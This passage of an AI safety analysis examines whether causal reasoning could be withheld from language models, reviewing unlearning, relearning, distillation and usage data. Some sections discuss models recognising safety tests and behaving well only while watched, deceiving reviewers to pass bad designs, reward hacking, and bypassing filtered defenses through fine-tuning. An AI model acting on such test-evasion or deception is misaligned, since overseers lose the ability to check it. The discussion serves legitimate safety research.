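A user can also supply what the training data lacked. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each answerable from the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes chosen material, stopped them from using the abstract. But all the defenses failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstract.

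For counterfactual reasoning, the missing material would be a method, and it is short. Take the earlier patient who took the hospital's drug and did not recover. A user who wants to know whether she would have recovered without it could write:

1. List the types of patient and the share of each.
2. Cross out every type that does not fit what happened to this patient.
3. Divide each remaining share by the total of the remaining shares.
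4. Add up the results for the types that recover without the drug.

With the same shares as before, these steps again give a chance of one in three. A model that can follow instructions and do arithmetic could get this right even if it had never been trained on a counterfactual. The method for the interventional question about the same hospital fits in one sentence, "Weight each group by its share of all patients."

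Some evidence suggests that written methods help. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a three-step template in which the model answers a question, answers it again after a stated change, then undoes the change and answers a third time. If the first and last answers differ, the model tries again. It took about four attempts on average to get a match. The method improved scores on several sets of altered mathematics and programming problems. Lin and colleagues argue that models struggle with such problems because their training data covers only the factual versions, but this overlooks how much ordinary text discusses what might have been. The problems also state the change outright, so solving them requires no abduction.

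All the models in that study had ordinary training, so the template may have drawn out a skill they already had. On CounterBench, a guided method helped GPT-4o greatly and GPT-3.5 hardly at all, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of general ability to use instructions. A filtered model that could still write software would very likely have that ability.

An attacker also gains more from giving the model a method than from giving it a fact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up a dangerous fact and paste it into a prompt gains little from the model, because they already have the fact. But someone who pastes in four lines of instructions can have the model apply them to thousands of cases. The user still has to provide the causal model, which in this example means the four types and their shares. Finding those is usually the hard part, and the instructions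 don't help with it.

Withholding the skill might work better against a model's own schemes, because a model that needs instructions must get them before it can plan a deception. This protection would be weakest for an agent that can search the web. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered ability from a few examples it finds with a search tool, and explanations of how to work out an action's effects are among the easiest things to find.

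## Could it be removed after training?

Filtering has to happen before training. If a finished model already reasons about causes, its developer can instead try to remove the skill by unlearning. This requires a forget set, a collection of examples on which performance should fall, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Unlearning usually takes far less compute than training a new model.

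Nobody seems to have published an attempt to make a model unlearn causal or counterfactual reasoning, though a limited search could have missed one. Researchers who study this reasoning in language models usually measure it or, like Lin and colleagues, try to improve it. Most unlearning experiments remove facts, but a few remove skills such as multiplication or programming, and those are the best available guide to what would happen if someone tried to remove causal reasoning.

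### How unlearning works

Suppose the developer wants a model to lose multiplication but keep addition. After "12 × 3 =", the model gives most of its probability to 36. Ordinary training produces this behaviour by reducing the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next token little probability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three ways of reversing it. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set, by minimising

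−(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set).

Each training step makes 36 less likely after "12 × 3 =" and keeps 15 likely after "12 + 3 =". Because the loss has no upper limit, further training can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped multiplying correctly. Maximum entropy training has a definite end point on the forget set, where every possible next token is equally likely.

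Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of training on its outputs. It pushes the activations at certain layers in a random direction on forget examples, while keeping them close to their original values on retain examples. If the forget examples are multiplication problems, the later layers then receive meaningless activations whenever the model reads one.

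Pruning deletes neurons, the individual units of the network. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, give each neuron a score,

score = average activity on the forget set / average activity on the retain set,

and delete the 2% with the highest scores. They then recalculate the scores and repeat, because other neurons sometimes take over the work of the deleted ones.

### Multiplication

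Lee and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on English text and arithmetic problems, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Here is its accuracy before and after:

| | Addition and subtraction (retain) | Multiplication and division (forget) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference, at one setting | 81.5% | 1.5% |
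| Maximum entropy | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

Two of the methods removed nearly all multiplication ability while lowering addition scores by six to eight points. RMU lowered addition by 26 points. The results of gradient difference were sensitive to the size of the training steps. Steps one-eighth smaller left multiplication at 83%, and steps two and a half times larger reduced addition to 18%.

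This is the cleanest removal of a skill in the literature covered here, but it may have removed memorised answers more than a skill. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so a model could have memorised the products of all 400 pairs, and the division problems reversed the same kind of multiplication. Memorisation would not work for all causal questions, because each new story or table has its own answers.

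The experiment also left the model able to get the same answers by addition. Anyone who wants 12 × 3 can ask for 12 + 12 + 12, much as a user could tell a model which weights to use for the hospital's patients.

### Programming and school mathematics

Programming is a more realistic target. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the ability to program from OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model from Meta, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. Reducing its accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced its accuracy on general text by 20%. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, they could reduce accuracy on code by only about 35%.

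They found it harder to separate Python from other programming languages than to separate code from general text. Counterfactual and interventional reasoning probably overlap more like Python and other programming languages than like code and general text, because two of the three steps in answering a counterfactual question (action and prediction) are interventional. A developer who wanted to remove one and keep the other should expect a worse tradeoff than 80% for 20%.

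Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried the same kind of pruning on newer models. The pruning removed school mathematics but spared programming. When they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of the neurons removed. They suspect the two skills share neurons, and in one model they found neurons that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers.

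Their own methods require no training and delete nothing. The intervention method watches each neuron as the model runs. If a neuron's activity looks more typical of the forget set than of the retain set, the method usually shifts it towards the retain set. The abstention method records the activations that the forget set produces and draws a box around them. For each neuron, the box covers

mean ± α × standard deviation,

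where α sets the size. If a new question produces activations inside the box, the system stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, a box with α between 15 and 20 held practically all the school mathematics problems and none of the programming ones.

For most of the skills tested, abstention lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80% of its original level, and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. But this withholds the skill only in the weaker sense. The model's weights are unchanged, so anyone with a copy can switch off the check and use the skill.

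It is also doubtful that such a box could hold causal reasoning. School mathematics problems resemble one another, but causal questions come up in subjects as different as medicine, cooking and software repair. A box large enough for all of them might well include most other questions about those subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can remove only what a dataset captures, and that finer analysis would be needed to separate one skill from another that relies heavily on it. They saw some of this difficulty with languages. Their intervention method removed English, Spanish or Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly harmed the model's ability in at least one other language.

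### Collateral damage

Abilities or subjects can share internal structure in a model, which researchers call entanglement. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They made 100 forget sets, each containing 50 Wikipedia passages on one topic, and applied several unlearning methods to two open models. The harshest method was gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set without protecting the model's other knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 points for other passages on the same topic, and 2.9 points for unrelated topics.

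So damage to unrelated topics was almost a third of the intended damage. The other methods changed the models much less, but the harm spread in the same order. Su and colleagues could predict much of the spread in advance from the texts alone, mainly from how similar the forget set was to the text being tested. Their prediction program explained about 70% of the variation in how far damage from gradient ascent spread on a topic it had never seen. A developer could use a program like this to screen a forget set of causal questions before unlearning anything. Unlearning causal reasoning without wider damage looks unpromising, because such questions would have something in common with text on nearly every topic.

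*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether entanglement causes the damage. The researchers trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. To separate biology from other subjects, they used selective gradient masking, the training method that steers a subject into a reserved part of the network. One model trained without it, one used it throughout, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training. The researchers then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model, leaving the reserved part in place.

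For the same amount of biology forgotten, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one. This held for RMU and for a form of gradient difference that concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. With the third method, which moves the weights as far as possible from their starting values while training on the retain set, the drop on other subjects was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. Performance fell more on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than on distant ones.

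Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training method may have changed more than entanglement. Still, the models shared the same data and unlearning methods, so the result is much better evidence than a correlation. It suggests that a developer who planned to remove causal reasoning later should separate it from everything else during training. That would require a large amount of text that doesn't involve causal reasoning, which was also the obstacle to using selective gradient masking on its own.

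### Removing theory of mind

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes, is the skill closest to what a deceiver needs. In a typical test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Sam reads the label without looking inside. The model has to say that Sam expects chocolate. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that most affect such answers. They excluded any that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones with an average value.

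Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced its score on these tests. Random changes had no such effect. The models' predictions of ordinary text hardly got worse, but the removal was less precise than this suggests, because most of the models also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and understanding, and at copying out a sequence they had just read.

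Wu and colleagues traced the effect to how the models track word positions. The models may therefore have failed the popcorn test because they lost track of who had read what, not because they had lost the idea of a false belief. In models that handle position differently, the researchers found no small set of parameters with this effect, and one model's score improved.

An attempt to remove causal reasoning could produce the same illusion. To solve the hospital problem, a model has to match each recovery rate with the right group of patients. If unlearning damaged this ability, the model would be bad at reading tables and would fail every such problem. Its developer might then wrongly conclude that it could no longer reason about interventions.

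### When the reasoning collapses

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so removed knowledge can appear in the reasoning as well as the answer. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) studied models that were supposed to forget facts about fictional authors. Some methods changed the final answer but left the facts in the written reasoning. Another method, R²MU, scrambles the activations behind the reasoning steps and uses a collection of mathematical reasoning to protect the model's general ability. With R²MU, the model repeated itself or wrote gibberish on 95% to 100% of prompts about the forgotten authors and couldn't complete its reasoning.

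Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a similar trade-off for models that handle images as well as text. Existing unlearning methods either left substantial traces of the information to be removed in the model's reasoning or severely damaged its ability to reason.

A model that collapses only when asked about a few authors is still useful for almost everything else. If the forget set were causal reasoning, the model could collapse on most requests for advice, plans and repairs.

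Maccoby and Wang avoid the collapse by leaving the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning. When it finds a fact the model is meant to forget, the system cuts the reasoning off and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards "I don't know". In their tests, this removed the facts from every answer and from nearly all the reasoning, without any collapse.

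For causal reasoning, the classifier would have to recognise sentences such as "The upload worked on the old version, so the fault is in the new one." A good classifier probably could. But cutting off the reasoning there would also prevent the model from fixing the app, because the fix depends on that diagnosis.

### Relearning

Skills removed from a model tend to come back quickly with a small amount of further training, which is called relearning. Lee and colleagues showed that even a removal that looks perfect may not prevent this. They trained a second model, which they call the oracle, that never saw multiplication or division. They then trained the original model to match the oracle's outputs on every kind of text, including multiplication problems, until the two were almost indistinguishable.

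Next, they fine-tuned both on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps. The original model recovered the skill much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened when the forgotten skill was Korean and the retained one was English. So two models can behave alike even if one lacks a skill and the other has only stopped showing it, but we can sometimes tell them apart by how fast they learn it in further training.

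In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for why unlearned facts return after fine-tuning. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it forgets the fact, but also because it becomes worse at representing what "capital" means or what kind of word should follow "is". By their measure, unlearning the sentence about Paris also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Later fine-tuning on other facts repairs the parts that these facts share, which also restores the fact about Paris.

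Their experiments support this. In 50 unlearning runs on dangerous knowledge, they noted when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning on different facts could reverse most of the forgetting that happened after that point, but not the forgetting before it. So removal lasted only when it did practically no damage to anything else.

CIR is a method for staying below that limit. Before calculating each change to the weights, it removes patterns in the activations and training signals that are common to many texts, so that only what is specific to the target remains. Sondej and Yang report that on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy on the dangerous facts by more than 30 times as much as the best rival method, measured after a fine-tuning attack, and did a thirtieth of the damage to general performance.

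CIR is poorly suited to removing causal reasoning. It treats common patterns as irrelevant and protects them, and it works best when it calculates those patterns from the forget set itself. If the forget set contains causal questions about medicine, baking and software, the common pattern is causal reasoning, so CIR would probably protect that and remove knowledge of the three subjects instead.

Relearning causal reasoning would also be harder to prevent than relearning dangerous facts. To restore a model's knowledge of a virus, somebody has to find relevant biology papers. But almost any useful fine-tuning data, such as repair manuals or customer complaints, would exercise causal reasoning, so a company fine-tuning the model could restore that ability by accident.

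### Copying the model without the skill

Lee and colleagues did find a way to make removal last longer. They took an unlearned model and trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. Companies already use this process, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The new network learned only the abilities that the old one still showed. In some cases, it relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as the oracle. The results were weaker after RMU, which had damaged addition more and left more of the multiplication ability in place.

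Their distillation took as many training steps as the original training. A cheaper version only partly randomises the unlearned model before repairing it by imitation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α slows relearning but makes the repair require more computing power. At its strongest, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power of retraining. Developers would need to label only 0.01% of the training data.

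The method worked less well when the researchers tried to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. With α at 0.25, the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, the value they had used for arithmetic, it fell to 25%, no better than guessing. They had repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google trained it on, and they expect a company with more computing power could avoid most of this loss.

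But distillation copies whatever the old model still does. Suppose unlearning has made a model fail formal causal questions, but it still predicts that a loaf will sink if someone opens the oven early. The new model will learn to make that prediction and millions like it, and it may learn causal reasoning from them just as the old one did. To prevent this, the developer would first have to make the old model bad at predicting the results of actions in ordinary text, which would make the new model bad at it too.

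### What would the forget set contain?

To make a model unlearn something, somebody has to list what it should forget. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, point out that this is hard even when the target is a single person or event, because the model's knowledge of it comes from many documents and it is often unclear which ones matter. They have the model write the list instead. If the target is Harry Potter, the model lists facts such as "Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort", and training then suppresses them. The process repeats, so that later lists can include facts that earlier ones missed.

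This approach relies on the target being a set of facts. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work. Causal reasoning is even more general, because it can produce causal statements that aren't on any list.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* for a stricter definition of "unlearning". They would use the term only for removing the influence of a specific part of the training data, and would count the removal as successful only if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without that part. They call an ability that comes from certain examples but extends beyond them a "derived capability". Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and then has to unlearn them. If the model refuses the original problems but keeps its improved ability to solve new ones,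 it still benefits from those solutions. To detect this, an evaluator would need to test the model on unfamiliar problems and compare it with one that never saw the solutions.

Under this definition, removing causal reasoning for safety isn't unlearning, because the developer starts with a policy about what the model should be able to do, not a set of documents. Yoon and colleagues consider such goals worthwhile but want a different name for them.

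Their test also shows why it is difficult to choose a forget set here. If a developer chose the public examples from CLadder, perfect unlearning would leave the skill intact, because a model trained without those examples would still learn about causes from everything else. If she chose all the text from which a model might learn causal reasoning, perfect unlearning would do as much damage as the broadest filter for causal text.

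## What useful work could a model do without it?

Whichever way a developer withheld causal reasoning, the cost would depend on how much of what people want from AI requires it.

### How many questions are causal?

*CausalQuest* (Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2024) classed 42% of 13,500 real questions in English as causal. The questions came in equal parts from the question-and-answer site Quora, search engines and conversations with AI chatbots. The causal share was 59% for Quora, 46% for chatbots and 22% for search engines.

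GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model, did most of the sorting. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 500 questions by hand and classed 238 (48%) as causal, so the true share by their definition may be slightly above 42%.

That definition is broad. A question counts as causal if answering it involves, at any point, inferring an effect from a cause, a cause from an effect, or whether one thing causes another. "Should I learn how to swim?" counts because the answer depends on what swimming would lead to. Any request for a way to achieve something also counts. This includes requests for code, since the code is the cause and the program's behavior is the effect.

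*CausalQA*, by Bondarenko, Wolska and colleagues, identified causal questions by their wording and put their share among search-engine questions much lower, at 5% or more. Ceraolo and colleagues tried similar wording-based rules on their own 13,500 questions and picked out less than 7% of them.

A model without causal reasoning could still answer some causal questions, so neither figure is the share it would get wrong. One question in *CausalQuest* asks when and why Constantinople became Istanbul, and a model can answer it by repeating what historians have written. Ceraolo and colleagues had people rate GPT-4o's answers to 50 of the causal questions. GPT-4o did well when it only had to look up knowledge, but struggled to foresee effects. A model that kept its causal facts and lost only the ability to reason about them could still explain how to get wine out of a carpet. It would have trouble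 with questions whose answers depend on circumstances nobody has written about, such as whether a particular person should leave her job.

### What people use chatbots for

Each month, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to sort a million consumer ChatGPT requests by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results for September 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with its model Claude by what Claude produced. It covers ordinary chat and Cowork, a version of Claude that carries out longer tasks.

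Neither company sorts its data by Pearl's levels, so the last column below is a rough judgement of the highest level a good answer usually needs. Other people would judge some cases differently.

| Product | Use | Share | Highest level usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, health) | 28% | Interventional |
| ChatGPT | Seeking information | 24% | Associational |
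| ChatGPT | Writing | 21% | Associational |
| ChatGPT | Images and other media | 9% | Associational |
| ChatGPT | Programming, maths and data analysis | 5% | Counterfactual, for debugging |
| Claude | Explanations | 17% | Counterfactual, for why a particular thing happened |
| Claude | Documents and reports | 15% | Associational |
| Claude | Guidance | 11% | Interventional |
| Claude | Code and technical work | about 17% | Counterfactual, for debugging |

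The 2025 figure for seeking information comes from *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary published by the United Nations University.

By this count, slightly more than half of ChatGPT requests are of kinds a purely associational model could mostly handle, and about a third are of kinds it mostly could not. Writing is in the first group, although some of it, such as a fundraising letter, works only if the author can predict how readers will react. David Deming, an economist who helped analyse OpenAI's data, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" requests involve text that already exists, such as summarising a document, cutting it to length or translating it.

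The categories can overstate or understate how much causal reasoning a message needs. Tutoring makes up about 10% of all messages according to UNU, and the table counts it as practical guidance, although a model needs little causal reasoning to test somebody on French verbs. One of UNU's examples of seeking information, a question about what to look for in a health plan, is a request for advice.

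Counting messages also gives a birthday poem the same weight as a business decision. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of work requests in the United States in early 2026, compared with 11.8% for writing up or recording information. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) concludes that ChatGPT provides economic value by supporting decisions. Choosing between options requires predicting what each would lead to, so removing interventional reasoning would probably reduce a model's value to users by more than a third.

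### Debugging a program

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout program on the day a sale begins. In the week before, the program crashed on 2 in every 1,000 orders. In the week after, it crashes on 100 out of 10,000, or 10 in every 1,000.

A model limited to associations could detect the rise in crashes and alert the engineers. It could find that crashes are especially common when a basket contains only sale items, and forecast next week's crashes if nobody changes anything. But the new version and the sale started at the same time, so it couldn't determine which caused the rise. It might still recommend going back to the old version, because its training text describes many engineers doing that after a bad release, but it would give the same advice if the sale were entirely to blame.

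To do better, the model has to work out from the code what each change would do. The new version calculates the average price of the full-price items in a basket, so it divides by zero and crashes when there are none. Both versions crash when the customer's bank is slow to reply, which happens more often during a sale. Of the week's 10,000 orders, 80 had no full-price items and 30 had a slow reply from the bank. Ten of these orders had both problems, so together the two problems account for all 100 crashes.

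An engineer proposes a patch that skips the calculation when a basket has no full-price items. It would have saved 70 of the 100 orders, because the other 30 would have crashed anyway. A model with interventional reasoning can therefore predict that the patch will reduce crashes to about 3 in 1,000 while the sale lasts. A model that knew only the history would expect a return to 2 in 1,000, and might conclude that the patch was faulty when crashes stayed above that rate.

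Then a customer complains that her order crashed, and the shop asks a counterfactual question: would it have gone through on the old version? If the shop knows only that her order crashed, the chance is 70%. If it also knows that her basket contained only sale items, the chance is 70 in 80, or 88%. If the bank's records also show a prompt reply, the order would certainly have gone through. Using these facts to narrow down what happened in her case is the abduction step. A model without counterfactual reasoning could forecast the effect of the patch on next week's orders but could not work backwards from her crash.

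Engineers can often avoid the problem by rerunning the order on the old version. If the logs recorded her basket and the bank's response time, they can answer the question without inferring hidden facts. Losing only the counterfactual level would therefore limit a model less in software than in fields where nobody can replay events, though losing the interventional level would limit it much more. The example also makes debugging look easier than it is, because the faults are given. Finding them usually takes well-chosen experiments, as it did with the simulated greenhouses and data centres in *ACED*.

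### Treating a patient

Similarly, in the earlier example of the hospital's drug, a model could forecast from the records alone that 130 of the next 200 similar patients will recover. That is enough to plan how many beds the hospital will need, provided the doctors keep prescribing as they do now. But predicting that more would recover if everyone got the drug requires the interventional level.

A model without the counterfactual level could still recommend the drug, but it could not judge whether the drug had harmed a particular patient. It would therefore also lack the caution about harm described earlier.

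### Systems that only predict

Some very useful AI systems have no general ability to reason about causes. Each turns one kind of input into one kind of output, and people decide what to do with the result.

A translation system learns from sentences paired with their translations. Occasionally it has to get a causal relationship right. In "The ladder did not fit in the van because it was too long", "it" refers to the ladder, and French needs a feminine pronoun for the ladder (*échelle*) but a masculine one for the van (*fourgon*). If the sentence ended with "too short", "it" would refer to the van. But the system can learn this as a pattern in how people write about things that don't fit, without being able to plan how to load a van.

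Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. It learned from proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured. One of its main sources of evidence is a comparison of related proteins from different species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together, they are probably close in the folded protein, because a change at one often has to be offset at the other. This evidence is associational, and AlphaFold can use it without working out how the protein folds.

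A chemist can still use such a prediction to choose which protein to make, which is an intervention. This works when the sequence largely determines the shape, because it then matters little whether the sequence evolved or the chemist chose it. The prediction is less reliable for a damaging mutation. Most natural proteins fold properly because evolution has removed many that don't, so a system trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from.

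### Disturbing the weather

AI weather models are a harder case, because they learn only from records of past weather and nobody can experiment on the atmosphere. Pangu-Weather, built by the Chinese company Huawei, learned from reconstructions of the world's weather between 1979 and 2017. Given the present state of the atmosphere, it predicts the state some hours later. Its forecasts rival those of conventional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics.

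Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether it had learned any physics or only patterns. They started from the average atmosphere for a season and disturbed it in one place. Left alone, Pangu-Weather would not keep an average atmosphere still, so they subtracted this drift at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + f,

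where N is Pangu-Weather's forecast and f is any extra heating. With no disturbance and no heating, the average atmosphere then stays exactly as it is, so anything that develops must come from the disturbance.

Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training required local changes to spread gradually. Hakim and Masanam therefore expected a disturbance in one place to affect the whole globe at once, but in all four experiments the effects spread outwards in a physically realistic way.

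One experiment warmed the simulated air over part of the tropics by a tenth of a degree a day. Over the following weeks, waves spread into both hemispheres, more strongly in the winter hemisphere, much as theory predicts. Another experiment added a weak storm system over the North Pacific, which grew into a series of realistic storms in winter conditions but developed much less in summer conditions.

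They also created an area of low pressure several kilometres above the Pacific without the winds that normally circle it. This was a severe test, because such an imbalance rarely lasts long enough to appear in weather records. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at up to 5 metres per second. After three hours, it was moving at 10 metres per second and had begun to turn clockwise. By six hours, it was blowing almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as it should because of the Earth's rotation. The wind turned more slowly near the equator, where the effect of rotation is weak.

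The hurricane experiment comes closest to Pearl's idea of an intervention. A weak area of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic did not develop, but one deeper than about 5 hectopascals (roughly half a percent of normal air pressure) quickly intensified. Hakim and Masanam then removed all the water vapour from the air, leaving the other starting conditions unchanged, and the storm died out. In real weather, humidity varies with temperature and wind, so Pangu-Weather could not have copied this result from a similar day in its records.

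These comparisons are mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and did not run them on a conventional model, so the storms could be realistic in outline but wrong in detail. Researchers are still studying how faithfully such systems reproduce the behaviour of the atmosphere and other physical systems, for example in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts* (2025) and *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026).

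The results do not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. A model without data on severity would get the effect of the hospital's drug wrong, but Pangu-Weather's inputs include pressure, temperature, humidity and wind across the globe at 13 levels of the atmosphere, as well as conditions near the surface. These data leave out few important influences on the next few hours, and the order of events is known. Under those conditions, predicting what comes next is close to predicting what a change would do.

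Researchers can't use Pangu-Weather to answer questions about anything outside its list of variables. It has no variable for carbon dioxide or sea temperature, so they can't use it to test directly how hurricanes would behave over a warmer ocean.

Pangu-Weather seems to have some interventional knowledge, but only about the atmosphere. It has none about people, computers or its own off switch. That explains why it is safe much better than the fact that it learned only to predict. Hakim and Masanam chose what to change and worked out what the model's responses meant. They suggest that scientists could test many ideas quickly on such a system, then check the most promising ones with a conventional model.

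### The pull towards agents

Companies can earn money from narrow predictors, but developers of general assistants are moving towards systems that need more causal reasoning. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, people mostly used Claude for conversation in mid-2025, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced always-on agents that can keep working on complex projects.

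This shift makes the consumer figures a misleading guide to how much a developer would lose by giving up technical uses. Programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, but OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably understates technical use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) reports that coding was still the largest use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, and was moving from the chat window to software that calls the model directly.

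Anthropic also rated how much autonomy Claude had in producing each kind of output. Calculations, translations and short answers rated lowest, and apps, websites and games were near the top. Kinds of output with more autonomy tended to use more computing. Among work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Much of the work that needs little causal reasoning therefore brings in little money per request, because developers commonly charge businesses by the token.

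A person talking to a chatbot can supply the reasoning the chatbot lacks. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, which gives the user many chances to reject a bad idea. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produces the same kind of text has one human prompt. The worst result in that case is probably a poor article. But if the shop gave an agent one instruction to fix its checkout, the agent would have to predict the effect of its patch before applying it, because nobody else would be checking.

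A developer who withheld interventional reasoning could still sell translation, editing and search, but would struggle to sell agents that work unsupervised. Those agents are also the systems most able to deceive people or resist shutdown, so the developer would lose the most sales on the products where withholding this reasoning could improve safety most.

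## Could a developer withhold only part of it?

Developers who want to keep selling agents could withhold something narrower than interventional reasoning. The theorems about competence allow this, because an imperfect agent can have accurate causal knowledge in some areas and none in others, and a myopic agent needs very little causal knowledge. Other designs preserve a system's causal knowledge but remove its incentives to misuse that knowledge.

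### Science without people

A system with knowledge of physics and chemistry but not of people could be excellent at causal reasoning and still be unable to predict which lie would deceive someone.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge safety researchers to put more effort into systems that do without a model of people. One of their arguments is about checking a system's work. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system, with people reviewing the designs before construction. Suppose 80% of the designs are good, and the reviewers approve all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. Then 98% of the approved designs are good. If the AI understood the reviewers well enough to get nine-tenths of its bad designs past them, only 82% of the approved designs would be good, barely more than the 80% expected without any review.

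Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could do more harm in a system with an accurate model of people, because they think such a system is only a small change away from one that manipulates people.

A related proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use tools for inspecting the model's internals to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model could be very valuable, as AlphaFold's protein predictions suggest. But it couldn't help with most advice or writing, because these require knowing what people want or how they will read something. It also couldn't help with research on making AI safe for people. And its developers couldn't train it on human ratings of its answers, because it would learn what people like.

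Knowledge of people is hard to keep out entirely. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. A model trained on records of a city's electricity use would learn something about sleep and weekends, because demand falls every night and at the end of every week, but it would still be very far from knowing how to win a stranger's trust.

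Contact with people after training is a bigger problem. Every conversation gives the system evidence about the user, and the program that learned to bluff in the war game started with no knowledge of its opponent. This kind of ignorance would probably last in a system that works on formal problems and passes its results to a few specialists, but it would gradually disappear in one that talks to the public and learns from their reactions.

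### Hiding how the tests work

A developer could also withhold much less, by removing only text about how people test and monitor AI systems. A model can recognise a test more easily if it has read descriptions of similar ones, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* suggests another reason to filter such text. (LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI.) The paper cites a finding by Anthropic that training a model on text about undesirable behaviour makes the model more likely to behave that way. Reports of AI safety tests contain many descriptions of such behaviour.

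Most users would hardly notice the loss, though safety researchers would get less help from the model. Knowledge of AI testing also suits filtering fairly well because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents. But a model could recognize some tests without this knowledge. For example, an agent could become suspicious if it starts work at a simulated company and the first email it opens contains the password to its own off switch. An agent with a search tool could also look up the missing material. Nobody knows yet whether filtering would make a capable model much worse at spotting tests.

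### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) leave the agent's knowledge intact and change which plans it is rewarded for during training. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action in proportion to

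reward now + expected rewards later.

MONA replaces this with

reward now + the overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but each step has to look sensible to the overseer in advance.

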